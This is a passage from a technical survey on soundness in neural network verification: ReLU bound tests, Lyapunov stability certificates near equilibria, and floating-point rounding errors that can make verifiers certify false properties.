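The strict test is also sound, but it can require more boxes. With the non-strict test, the mean-value form encloses N in [0, 2] on [−1, 1], which proves N ≥ 0 with one box. With the strict test, all three neurons are unstable on that box, so each contributes a slope factor of [0, 1]. The slope interval becomes [0, 1] − 2·[0, 1] + [0, 1] = [−2, 2], which widens the enclosure to [−1, 3]. The loop then has to split down to boxes of width 1/2, and the proof takes seven boxes.

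The division 0/0 is a more serious problem. It occurs if a program uses the strict test and then computes u/(u − l) for a neuron with l = u = 0. One source of such neurons is a box with a fixed input. In the opening example of Roy and colleagues, all ten inputs have lower and upper bounds of 0, so any first-layer neuron with a zero bias has l = u = 0. A verifier also creates such boxes when it fixes an input because of monotonicity. For the example network on [0, 1], it sets x = 1, and the neuron's input x − 1 then has the interval [0, 0].

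In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0/0 produces NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through later calculations. If `lo` is NaN, `lo >= 0` and `lo < 0` are both false. A program that accepts a box only when `lo >= 0` will therefore safely keep splitting or give up, but one that accepts a box unless `lo < 0` will accept it without proof.

The reliable fix is to apply the non-strict test before dividing, because u − l is always positive when l < 0 < u. Some programmers instead add a tiny number η to the denominator, which avoids NaN but makes the bound invalid for unstable neurons. At y = u, the upper line then has the value u(u − l)/(u − l + η), which is slightly less than u, so the line passes below the ReLU. The error is smaller than η for each neuron, but no error is tolerable when the margin is exactly zero.

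Neuron splitting raises a similar question about where to put inputs at which the neuron's pre-activation value h is exactly zero. *PREMAP* (2024), which approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given output, puts them on the active side, so the two parts are h ≥ 0 and h < 0. A linear program cannot express the strict inequality h < 0, so it uses h ≤ 0, and the parts overlap where h = 0. This overlap is harmless because the active and inactive formulas agree there, and a proof on both closed parts still covers the whole region.

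The same reasoning improves the corner test of Gründler and colleagues, which misses the box [0, 1] for the example network because it counts a neuron at zero as inactive. We can instead require each neuron's input to be nonnegative at every corner or nonpositive at every corner. The inputs to the first layer's neurons are affine, so inputs that meet this condition at the corners also meet it on the whole box. If all these neurons are stable, the inputs to the next layer are also affine on the box, and the argument repeats. On [0, 1], the three inputs go from 1 to 2, from 0 to 1, and from −1 to 0, so the box passes.

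### Derivatives at the kink

The non-strict test needs more care for claims about derivatives, because the ReLU has slope 0 to the left of 0, slope 1 to the right, and no derivative at 0. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the ReLU's derivative as well as its value. It sets the derivative to 1 if l ≥ 0, to 0 if u ≤ 0, and to a value between 0 and 1 if l < 0 < u. If l = 0, the derivative of 1 is correct everywhere except at 0. If l = u = 0, the first two rules contradict each other, and the result depends on which one the program checks first.

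This does not affect a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. For any two different points in [0, u], the change in the ReLU's output divided by the distance between the points is 1, even if one of them is 0. The non-strict test in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) is therefore appropriate for its purpose.

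The non-strict test does affect claims about the derivative at every point. N has its maximum at x = 0, where its derivative does not exist. The test gives N a slope of exactly 1 on [−1, 0] and exactly −1 on [0, 1], so someone could wrongly conclude from these two leaves that N has a nonzero derivative everywhere on [−1, 1]. If we use the factor [0, 1] for every neuron with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, the slope interval on [0, 1] is [−1, 2], which contains 0, so the false conclusion no longer follows.

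A kink can also fall on the edge of a box. At x = 1, the slope of N is −1 on the left and 0 on the right, because N is 0 everywhere beyond 1. A certificate for [0, 1] with a slope of −1 covers movement from x = 1 into the box but not out of it. This matters for control barrier functions, which are used to show that a controller keeps a system within a safe set, because their conditions limit how fast the function may change as the system moves. If the system can cross a kink, the certificate needs boxes on both sides of it.

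Automatic differentiation, the method that machine learning software uses to compute derivatives, usually returns 0 for the derivative of the ReLU at 0. For N at x = −1 it then returns 0, although the slope on [−1, 0] is 1. It can also be wrong where the derivative exists. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at x = 0. The wider factor [0, 1] also covers these values. For this function it gives the slope interval [0, 2], which contains both the true derivative and the returned one.

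Gründler and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorems about derivatives by assuming a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU.

### Cases, symptoms and remedies

| Case | Symptom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict claim, isolated tie | Midpoints have ever smaller positive margins | Test the minimising corner; the claim is false |
| Final ReLU cuts both outputs to zero | Many counterexamples with margin 0 | Compare the values before the ReLU, in the query and in the software |
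| Non-strict claim, smallest margin 0 | One branch splits forever, with lower bounds rising towards 0 | Use a bound that is exact on stable boxes, or evaluate the corner in fractions |
| The same, but no exact bound is available | The same | Prove m ≥ −δ, or accept a δ-complete verdict |
| Neuron input with l = u = 0 | NaN in the bounds | Apply the non-strict test before dividing |
| Derivative claim at a kink | Neighbouring boxes give different slopes at a shared point | Use the factor [0, 1] whenever l ≤ 0 ≤ u |

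## Certifying a property that must be zero at a known point

Many exact zeros come from control engineering, where the task is to prove that a system settles at a chosen state. The proof uses a function that is zero at that state and positive around it. Because we know in advance where the margin is zero, we can treat the neighbourhood of that point separately.

### The two Lyapunov conditions

Suppose the state x of a system changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x), where f includes the effect of any controller. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. We choose coordinates that put the equilibrium at x = 0, the origin. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close and converge to it.

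A Lyapunov function V is like an energy that the system keeps losing. On a region around the origin it must meet two conditions:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x.
- The rate of change of V along trajectories, V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x), is negative for every x other than 0.

A trajectory that stays in the region then converges to the origin, the only place where V can stop falling. We show that it stays using a sublevel set, the set of states where V ≤ c. If this set lies inside the region without touching its boundary, no trajectory can leave the set, because V would have to rise.

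*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) includes the one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³ as one example. The system has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, and every state strictly between −1 and 1 converges to 0. The example network gives a Lyapunov function for this system, V(x) = 1 − N(x), which equals |x| on [−1, 1]. Its rate of change is V̇(x) = −|x|(1 − x²), which is −0.375 at x = 0.5 and about −0.01 at x = 0.01.

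### Why the box at the equilibrium never passes

Both V and V̇ are zero at the origin, so their enclosures on any box containing the origin contain zero, and no bound can be tight enough to pass a strict test there. On [0, 1/2], halving with plain intervals proves the claim on the right half each time but always leaves an unproved box next to 0, as it did next to x = 1 in the attempt to prove N(x) ≥ 0. Weakening the claim to V̇(x) ≤ δ would let the loop finish, but V could then rise slowly, so we could not conclude that the system settles.

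For a trained network, the claim is often false near the origin. Suppose training produces V(x) = x² + 0.001x instead of x². Then V̇(x) = (2x + 0.001)(−x + x³), which is positive for x between −0.0005 and 0, so no amount of splitting can certify the claim there.

Many proofs of Lyapunov conditions use dReal, a solver for formulas with nonlinear functions of real numbers. It is δ-complete, so it may return a counterexample that violates the condition only to within a tolerance of δ. For V(x) = x² and the system above, V̇ is about −2x² near the origin, so dReal may return any point with |x| up to about √(δ/2). With δ = 0.001 this radius is 0.022, and reducing it to 10⁻⁶ requires δ = 2 × 10⁻¹². For V(x) = |x|, V̇ is about −|x|, so δ = 10⁻⁶ is enough to reach the same radius.

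### Cutting out a small box or ball

The simplest method leaves out a hole around the origin, such as the box where every coordinate is smaller than h in absolute value. In one dimension, making the hole tiny adds little computation. With h = 10⁻⁶, the loop needs 19 cuts of [0, 1/2] before the remaining box lies inside the hole.

The resulting certificate does not directly cover the hole, but it limits how far a trajectory can go after entering it. Let c₁ be the largest value of V on the hole, and let {V ≤ c₂} be a larger sublevel set inside the region. Outside the hole, V falls at some minimum rate, so every trajectory from {V ≤ c₂} reaches the hole in finite time. The trajectory may leave the hole again, but it stays in {V ≤ c₁} because all states with higher values of V lie outside the hole, where V falls.

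The set {V ≤ c₁} can be much larger than the hole. For V(x, y) = x² + 10,000y² and h = 10⁻⁶, the largest value on the hole is about 10⁻⁸, so the set extends to x = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the size of the hole. A limit on the final error therefore has to come from c₁.

### Cutting out a sublevel set

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, leave out a sublevel set from the start. Their function V is the sigmoid of a network, so it is never exactly zero and small violations near the origin are unavoidable. They choose levels c₁ < c₂ and prove two conditions:

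1. V̇ is negative wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂.
2. Wherever {V ≤ c₂} reaches the boundary of the box under study, the system moves inward.

Their theorem then guarantees that a trajectory starting in either sublevel set never leaves it, and that every trajectory from the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time. It does not guarantee that the trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

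The first condition has to include the lower edge, V = c₁, which the printed formula leaves out. If V changed at the rate −(V − c₁), it would fall at every level above c₁ but never reach c₁.

Choosing the two levels usually takes a bisection search with a new proof at each step. Li and colleagues instead adjust them within a single run of α,β-CROWN. The verifier searches for counterexamples in the boxes with the worst bounds, then raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude any it finds. Boxes that have already passed need no rechecking, because the band between the levels only shrinks. On six two-dimensional problems, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds each, while dReal took 114 to 39,265 seconds. For a cart-pole with four state variables, α,β-CROWN took about 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

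Proving the decrease on even a very thin band of V values is useful. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, the verifier took about 58 hours and proved the decrease only for V between 0.2 and 0.20001. The proof shows that the quadrotor never leaves {V ≤ 0.2}, but not that it settles anywhere in that set. The evidence for settling comes from simulated trajectories and from attacks that found no violation.

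### Separate proofs for the inner and outer regions

A proof without a hole needs a different argument near the origin. Liu and colleagues write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of derivatives of f at the origin and g is the remainder. If the linear system dx/dt = Ax is stable, a standard matrix equation, PA + AᵀP = −Q, gives a quadratic Lyapunov function V_P(x) = xᵀPx for it. Here Q is any positive definite matrix, such as the identity. For the full system, V_P still falls wherever

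2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖²,

where r is slightly less than the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Both sides are zero at the origin, so dReal may return a false counterexample near it.

The mean value theorem removes this difficulty. Since g(0) = 0, the size of g(x) is at most ‖x‖ times the largest derivative of g between 0 and x. It is therefore enough to prove

2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

on a sublevel set {V_P ≤ c}, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. At the origin the left side is 0 and the right side is positive, so the margin is positive and an ordinary subdivision proof can finish.

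For dx/dt = −x + x³, we have A = −1 and g(x) = x³. With Q = 1, the equation gives P = 1/2, and the test becomes 3x² ≤ r. It holds for |x| up to about 0.57, while the original inequality holds almost up to 1, so the method proves a smaller region. The smaller region does not always matter. For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, dReal proved the derivative condition for every state within a millisecond, so the pendulum settles from any starting point.

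A neural Lyapunov function W can extend a guarantee of convergence beyond a small inner region {V_P ≤ c}. Liu and colleagues prove that W decreases at no less than some fixed rate wherever c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂, that {W ≤ c₁} lies inside the inner region, and that {W ≤ c₂} does not touch the boundary of the region under study. Every trajectory from {W ≤ c₂} then enters the inner region and converges to the origin. In the one-dimensional example, take W(x) = |x|, c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.9. W decreases at a rate of at least 0.17 wherever 0.5 ≤ W ≤ 0.9, and {W ≤ 0.5} lies inside the inner region, so every state in [−0.9, 0.9] converges to 0. The values of W near the origin do not affect the argument, so W need not be zero there.

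Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, checks a stronger property. The network V should satisfy ∇V(x)·f(x) = −ω(x) for a chosen positive function ω, such as ‖x‖². The residual R(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) + ω(x) measures its error. If |R(x)| ≤ εω(x) for some ε < 1, then V falls at a rate of at least (1 − ε)ω and differs from the exact solution by at most a fraction ε. Both sides of this inequality are also zero at the origin, so the proof has three steps:

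1. Replace V(x) with V(x) − V(0) − ∇V(0)·x. This makes V, R and their first derivatives exactly zero at the origin.
2. Find α > 0 such that ω(x) ≥ α‖x‖² on a ball around the origin, and prove that the matrix of second derivatives of R has norm at most 2εα there. Taylor's theorem then gives |R(x)| ≤ εα‖x‖² ≤ εω(x).
3. Outside the ball, prove |R(x)| ≤ εω(x) directly.

Step 2 compares the second derivatives with a positive constant, so its margin does not have to be zero at the origin. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with ω(x) = x² and V(x) = x²/2, the residual is x⁴ and its second derivative is 12x². With ε = 0.3, step 2 succeeds on the ball of radius 0.2, because 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 is less than 0.6. Step 3 succeeds for 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.5, because x⁴ ≤ 0.25x² there.

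For a pendulum on [−1, 1]², α,β-CROWN proved ε = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for a network with 400 hidden neurons in two minutes, using a ball of radius 0.1. Liu found that a smaller ball made the proof outside the ball harder, while a larger one made the second-derivative check harder.

These results assume that the origin is asymptotically stable, which a small residual does not prove. For example, nonzero solutions of dx/dt = x move away from the origin, but V(x) = −x²/2 satisfies the equation with zero residual when ω(x) = x². A separate argument, such as the one from linearisation, has to establish stability first.

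### Building the zero into the network

Linearisation gives no quadratic Lyapunov function for some systems that converge to 0, such as dx/dt = −x³, where A = 0. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) covers such systems if their leading term is stable on its own and homogeneous, meaning that scaling x by a positive factor s scales the term by sᵈ for some fixed d.

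The method starts with a proved Lyapunov function V_p for the leading term and multiplies it by a positive correction:

H(x) = V_p(x)·exp(N_θ(x) − N_θ(0)),

where N_θ is an ordinary tanh network. The exponential is never zero, so H is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere for every choice of weights. The first Lyapunov condition therefore needs no subdivision. H also falls in some neighbourhood of the origin for every choice of weights, but the size of that neighbourhood depends on them.

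The form of H also lets us divide out the zero in the second condition. Write G(x) = N_θ(x) − N_θ(0). For dx/dt = −x + x³ and V_p(x) = x², we get

Ḣ(x)/H(x) = −(1 − x²)(2 + xG′(x)).

For dx/dt = −x³, we also divide by x², which leaves −2 − xG′(x). This quotient tends to −2 at the origin. If |G′(x)| is at most 10, it is negative for |x| < 0.2. The paper's general bound is slightly looser and proves this within a radius of 0.18.

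A solver must then prove that the quotient is negative in the rest of the sublevel set, and that the set does not touch the boundary of the domain. Together these proofs show that every trajectory starting in the set converges to the origin. Liu completed them for two planar systems. One has a cubic leading term with no polynomial Lyapunov function, and its proof took dReal 346 seconds and α,β-CROWN 53 seconds. The other is a model of two electrical machines, for which dReal took 1,045 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds. For a ten-dimensional system, Liu only tested about a million random points, and describes the result as numerical evidence rather than a certificate.

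### Hyperlyve

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use ReLU networks as Lyapunov functions. Their tool finds every region on which the network V is linear, and checks on each that V is positive and that it decreases along trajectories. V takes its minimum over a region at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners shows whether it is positive. The gradient of V is constant on the region, so to check the decrease the tool only has to bound the dynamics f. It does this with linear bounds and linear programs, and bisects when they are inconclusive.

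The origin must be a vertex of these regions. If it were not, V would be linear along some short segment centred at the origin. A linear function that is zero at the centre of a segment is either zero along the whole segment or negative on one half, and both violate the first condition. Even a tiny error in the vertex's position can violate it. For example, the function |x − 10⁻⁹| − 10⁻⁹ has its vertex at x = 10⁻⁹, so it is zero at x = 0 but negative for 0 < x < 2 × 10⁻⁹.

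Training is unlikely to place the vertex exactly at the origin, so Yarbrough and colleagues fix the biases of the first hidden layer at zero. The boundaries where its neurons switch then all pass through the origin. After each round of training, they subtract V(0) from the output bias.

The tool still excludes the box around the origin where every coordinate is at most 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. Yarbrough and colleagues give exclusion radii of about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL and 10⁻² for LyZNet, two tools that use dReal, and about 0.1 in rescaled units for the two-stage method of Li and colleagues. They attribute their smaller excluded region to the constant gradients, which leave fewer quantities to bound. Near the origin, the decrease is also larger for a piecewise-linear V than for a smooth one. At a distance of 10⁻⁶, it is typically proportional to 10⁻⁶ for a piecewise-linear function and to 10⁻¹²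 for a quadratic one.

In the most direct comparison, the verifiers received the same valid Lyapunov functions and left out the same hole. The competitors were α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition. The times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

| System and number of state variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lorenz system, 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
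| Robot arm with neural controller, 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model, 3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Epidemic model, 5 | 139.7 | over 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model, 7 to 10 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor and α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor. The advantage is large on the harder systems, but the developers chose the tests, and their Lyapunov networks have at most 48 hidden neurons. The number of linear regions can grow very quickly with network size.

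Some competitors certify only a sublevel set, while Yarbrough and colleagues also claim to certify the whole domain. However, their three tests do not check that trajectories stay in the domain. One of their benchmarks is the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ on [−10, 10]². A trajectory from (10, 10) leaves this square at once, and x₁ rises to about 8,100 before it falls. The trajectory returns because the system is known to be stable everywhere, but a proof about the square alone cannot establish that. Apart from the hole, the proof is valid for any sublevel set that does not touch the boundary. Such a set is easy to find here because the lowest value of V on the boundary is at a vertex that the tool has already computed.

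### What can happen inside the hole

Li and colleagues say that leaving out a small enough set suffices for most practical needs. This is reasonable if the user only needs the system to end up close to the target and the set {V ≤ c₁} is small in physical units. But a check that leaves out such a set does not prove asymptotic stability.

The equilibrium may be in the wrong place. For example, the system dx/dt = −(x − h/2) settles at h/2, but V(x) = |x| falls everywhere outside the hole of radius h, so the certificate is the same as for a system that settles at 0. Li and colleagues report that two earlier published methods trained controllers whose output at the origin was not the value needed to hold the system there, so the origin was not an equilibrium and the claims of convergence were unsound. Their own controller subtracts the network's value at the target, which makes its output there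 correct for every choice of weights.

Even with f(0) = 0 and a stable linearisation, trajectories can settle elsewhere in the hole. Consider

dx/dt = −x(x² − h²/16)(x² − h²/4).

The origin is stable, but it attracts only the states with |x| < h/4. Every trajectory that enters the hole from outside stops at h/2 or −h/2. The linearisation shows that trajectories starting in some neighbourhood of the origin converge to it, but that neighbourhood may be smaller than the hole.

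To rule this out, we need a proved inner region that contains all of {V ≤ c₁}. The derivative test of Liu and colleagues can provide one if the dynamics are smooth and the linearisation is stable. A bound on the second derivatives of f gives ‖Dg(x)‖ ≤ M‖x‖ near the origin, and the test then succeeds for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ r/(2‖P‖M). For dx/dt = −x + x³ we can take M = 3 on [−1, 1], which gives a radius of about 1/3, more than 300,000 times the radius of Hyperlyve's hole. Adding this check would let Hyperlyve prove that such a system converges to the origin, rather than only that it comes close.

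## Keeping the certificate sound under floating-point rounding

The loop's soundness proof requires a valid enclosure for every leaf, and the calculations so far have used exact arithmetic to obtain it. Verifiers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds every result to fit. A bound can therefore be slightly too high or too low, and the verifier may report that it has proved a false property. The software that runs the network also rounds, so its outputs can differ from those of the function the verifier analysed.

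### How rounding breaks an enclosure

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and a 64-bit one has 53. By default, a processor rounds each result to the nearest such number. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is 0. Between 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and 2²⁵, the 32-bit numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds to 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 instead of 1.

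Outward rounding avoids this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It encloses the sum 2²⁴ + 1 in [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2]. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2], which contains the true value 1.

The same error can produce a false proof. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, for x in [0, 1].

Rounding can make a verifier certify a false claim. For inputs in [0, 1], a network that computes f(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ returns x in exact arithmetic, so the claim "f(x) stays below 0.5" is false. After the addition, the exact interval is [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 1], but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both ends to 2²⁴. The subtraction then gives output bounds of [0, 0], and the verifier accepts the claim as proved. Outward rounding instead raises the upper end to 2²⁴ + 2, which gives output bounds of [0, 2] and leaves the claim undecided.

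Splitting does not tighten this enclosure. On every box [a, b] with 0 ≤ a < b ≤ 1, outward rounding gives [0, 2] again, because the 32-bit format has no numbers between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. Rounding can widen an enclosure by an amount that does not shrink with the box, so halving is certain to end in a proof only if the smallest margin is larger than that amount. This amount is usually tiny. In the 17-box proof that the example network satisfies N(x) ≥ −0.01, it is zero, because every number in the enclosures is a fraction with a small power of 2 as its denominator.

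Rounding can also make an input box too small. The 64-bit floating-point number closest to 0.3 is slightly below 0.3, so a box stored as [0, 0.3] leaves out the values just below 0.3 and 0.3 itself. To cover them, the verifier has to move the upper endpoint to the next larger floating-point number. Rounding the midpoint when splitting a box is harmless as long as both halves use the same stored number as their shared endpoint.

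### Three meanings of "the network"

A certificate may be about any of three objects:

- the network in real arithmetic, with the weights that its designer wrote down,
- the stored weights, evaluated exactly,
- the program that runs on particular hardware, in a particular order of operations.

Suppose a designer specifies g(x) = 0.1x − 0.3 on [3, 4] and wants to know whether g(x) ≥ 0. The smallest value is at x = 3, where 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 is zero on paper. Binary formats cannot store 0.1 or 0.3 exactly, which changes the result:

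| Value of g(3) | 64-bit | 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On paper | 0 | 0 |
| Stored weights, exact arithmetic | about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about −7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| As computed | about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 |

With 32-bit weights, the claim is true on paper, false for the stored weights, and true for the program. With 64-bit weights, it is true in all three cases, but the claim g(3) ≤ 0 is true only on paper. A processor that rounds only once, after the subtraction, returns the exact value for the stored weights, so the program's result depends on the processor as well as the number format.

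Training usually produces the stored weights directly, so a trained network often has no separate mathematical version. But the network those weights define still differs from the program that runs it. Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, still has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to define one for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. The file that a verifier reads therefore does not specify exactly what the deployed program will compute.

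### Sound bounds that miss the program's output

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds, though computed in floating point, contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output of the deployed program. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for interval arithmetic with outward rounding.

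The proof uses the order of additions. Let ω be 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic or 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, and suppose a neuron adds ω, 1 and 1. A program that computes (ω + 1) + 1 rounds to ω after each addition, so it returns ω. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + ω does not round, so its enclosure is the single value ω + 2. This enclosure contains the exact sum but not the program's output.

A program that always rounds up avoids this error but can make the opposite one. Adding ω, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 from left to right gives ω + 2, then ω + 4, then ω + 6, whether the program rounds up or to nearest. The exact sum is ω + 3.75, and a verifier that adds the three small numbers first obtains [ω + 2, ω + 4], which excludes ω + 6. If every operation is an addition and rounds up, the program's result is never below the verifier's lower bound. This no longer holds once a later layer multiplies by a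 negative weight, because an output that was too high is then too low.

If the verifier performs the same operations in the same order as the program, interval arithmetic with outward rounding contains the program's output. The proof goes through the calculation one operation at a time. For addition, suppose the program's numbers p and q lie in the verifier's intervals [a, b] and [c, d]. Then p + q lies between a + c and b + d, so the program's rounded sum lies between a + c rounded down and b + d rounded up, whatever rounding mode the program uses.

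The order in which a network's terms are added often cannot be known during verification. A mathematical library may add in a different order on another processor, and on a graphics processor the order may change between runs. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 different ways, so checking every order soon becomes impossible as sums get longer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

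Their experiments use networks built to exploit this difference by detecting the order or precision of the operations. For example, the expression (ω + 1 + 1) − ω gives 0 or 2 depending on the order of the additions, so a few neurons can detect how the software computes. Later layers can use this signal to change the network's behaviour in one environment but not in another. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks. The experiments show that the guarantee can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails for networks that nobody has tampered with.

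### Rounding errors in ordinary and manipulated networks

Earlier work showed that verifiers can certify an image classifier as robust even though the network, when run, classifies a nearby image differently. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether loose bounds might leave enough slack to absorb the rounding and prevent such errors. He tested a formally verified certifier that computes only with exact fractions. It accepts an image if each margin is larger than L·ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change and ε is the largest allowed distance from the image.

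The slack was not always enough. Murray collected 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at distances ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The distances were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, and between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic. His search found no false certificate for an ordinary test image at the distances normally used to test these classifiers, which range from 0.141 to 0.3.

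He then added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer of each classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, much as the network f adds and subtracts 2²⁴. In real arithmetic, this barely changes the classifiers. For the handwritten-digit classifier, a constant of one million increased the rounding errors about a millionfold. Its test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an image within that distance that the program classified differently. The same change to the other two classifiers led to 204 and 370 false certificates. These counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples.

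Rounding is thus a small risk for an ordinary network with comfortable margins, but a serious one for a network that has very large internal values or comes from an untrusted source. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish these cases, because the change barely affects L or the exact margins.

### Outward rounding and its cost

Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculation. The standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, includes modes that round every result down or every result up, so the hardware can do most of the work. For an affine layer z = Wx + b on a box with centre c and radius r, a verifier can proceed as follows:

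1. Compute Wc + b with every operation rounded down, and call the result p.
2. Compute Wc + b again with every operation rounded up, and call the result q.
3. Compute |W|r rounded up, and call the result s.
4. Return [p − s, q + s], with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up.

This takes three matrix–vector products instead of two. Rounding up the radius alone would not be enough, because the centre has its own rounding error. The stored radius must also be large enough for the interval around the stored centre to cover the original box.

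Linear bounds need similar care, since rounding can put an upper bound below the ReLU. For an unstable neuron with input interval [l, u], we can take any stored slope λ between 0 and 1 and compute the offset as the larger of −λl and u − λu, rounded up. The line λy + offset is then at least 0 at y = l and at least u at y = u. Since the ReLU is convex, the line bounds it from above on the whole interval. The verifier must also bound the rounding errors in the coefficients when it substitutes one layer into another.

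On an ordinary processor, switching repeatedly between rounding down and rounding up takes time. Verifiers commonly avoid this by storing the lower bound l as −l, because rounding −l up is the same as rounding l down. They can then round up throughout. Another option is to round to nearest and move each endpoint outward to the next floating-point number, which needs no special rounding mode but gives wider intervals.

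The verifier can also use the slower outward rounding only on the leaves, because the soundness proof depends only on their enclosures. An ordinary 32-bit search can choose the splits, and a second pass can then bound the leaves with outward rounding. In the 17-box proof, this takes 9 outward-rounded enclosures instead of 17. If a leaf fails the second pass, the verifier splits it again.

Outward rounding can also make the bounds less precise. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier from the ERAN toolkit that runs on graphics processors and accounts for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the released version certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers. Even after Murray modified it to undercount rounding error, it lost most of its real-arithmetic certificates on three of them.

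### An added error bound for each layer

To cover the program as well, we can bound how far its output may differ from the exact one. *TAO* (2025), a work on floating-point neural networks, sets out the standard model of rounding. Each operation multiplies the exact result by 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u and u = 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. After m operations, the combined relative error is at most

γₘ = mu/(1 − mu), provided that mu < 1.

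In a layer with n inputs, each term goes through at most one multiplication and n additions, including the one for the bias. This is true in any order of addition. If z holds the exact inputs to the layer and e limits the errors they already have, the errors after the layer are at most

|W|e + γₙ₊₁(|W|(|z| + e) + |b|).

The |W|e term accounts for errors carried over from earlier layers, and the other term accounts for the rounding errors added in this layer. A ReLU adds no rounding error and never increases an existing error. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, γₙ₊₁ is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic.

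For the example network on [−1, 1], the three hidden neurons have errors of at most about 4u, 2u and 4u. The output layer turns these into 4u + 2·2u + 4u = 12u and adds about 16u of rounding error. The program's output therefore differs from the exact one by at most 28u, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. This bound is nearly twenty times too large, since the actual difference never exceeds about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The lowest bound on any leaf in the 17-box proof is −1/128, or about −0.0078. It is still well above −0.01 after subtracting 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the same leaves prove that the 32-bit program satisfies N(x) ≥ −0.01.

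This bound covers every order of addition, so it is practically sound in that sense. It takes about two extra matrix–vector products per layer. A bound computed once on the original box is valid on all its parts, so the extra work is negligible in a long search. The formula assumes that no number becomes too large for the format. It also needs a small term for products so close to zero that the format cannot represent them with full relative precision.

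The error bound does not help when the smallest margin is exactly zero. For the claim N(x) ≥ 0, it guarantees only that the program's output is at least −1.7 × 10⁻⁶. A direct argument shows that the output is never negative. For x between 0 and 1, the exact sum x + 1 is at least 2x, and 2x is a floating-point number. Rounding preserves order, so the rounded sum is also at least 2x and the output is nonnegative. For x between −1 and 0, the program returns the rounded value of x + 1, which is also nonnegative.

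For f(x) = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, the same formula gives an error bound of about 6, while the true range on [0, 1] has width 1. When the error bound is this large, the program's output may be very different from that of the real-arithmetic function covered by the proof.

Murray builds a similar bound into his certifier. The certifier keeps the limit L for the exact network and requires each margin to exceed L·ε by enough to cover the rounding errors at every input within distance ε. It also checks that no value can overflow. It rejects every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. By accounting for rounding, it loses few certificates on all but one of his models. That model classifies small colour photographs, and measuring the errors against a 64-bit run of the network recovers most of its lost certificates.

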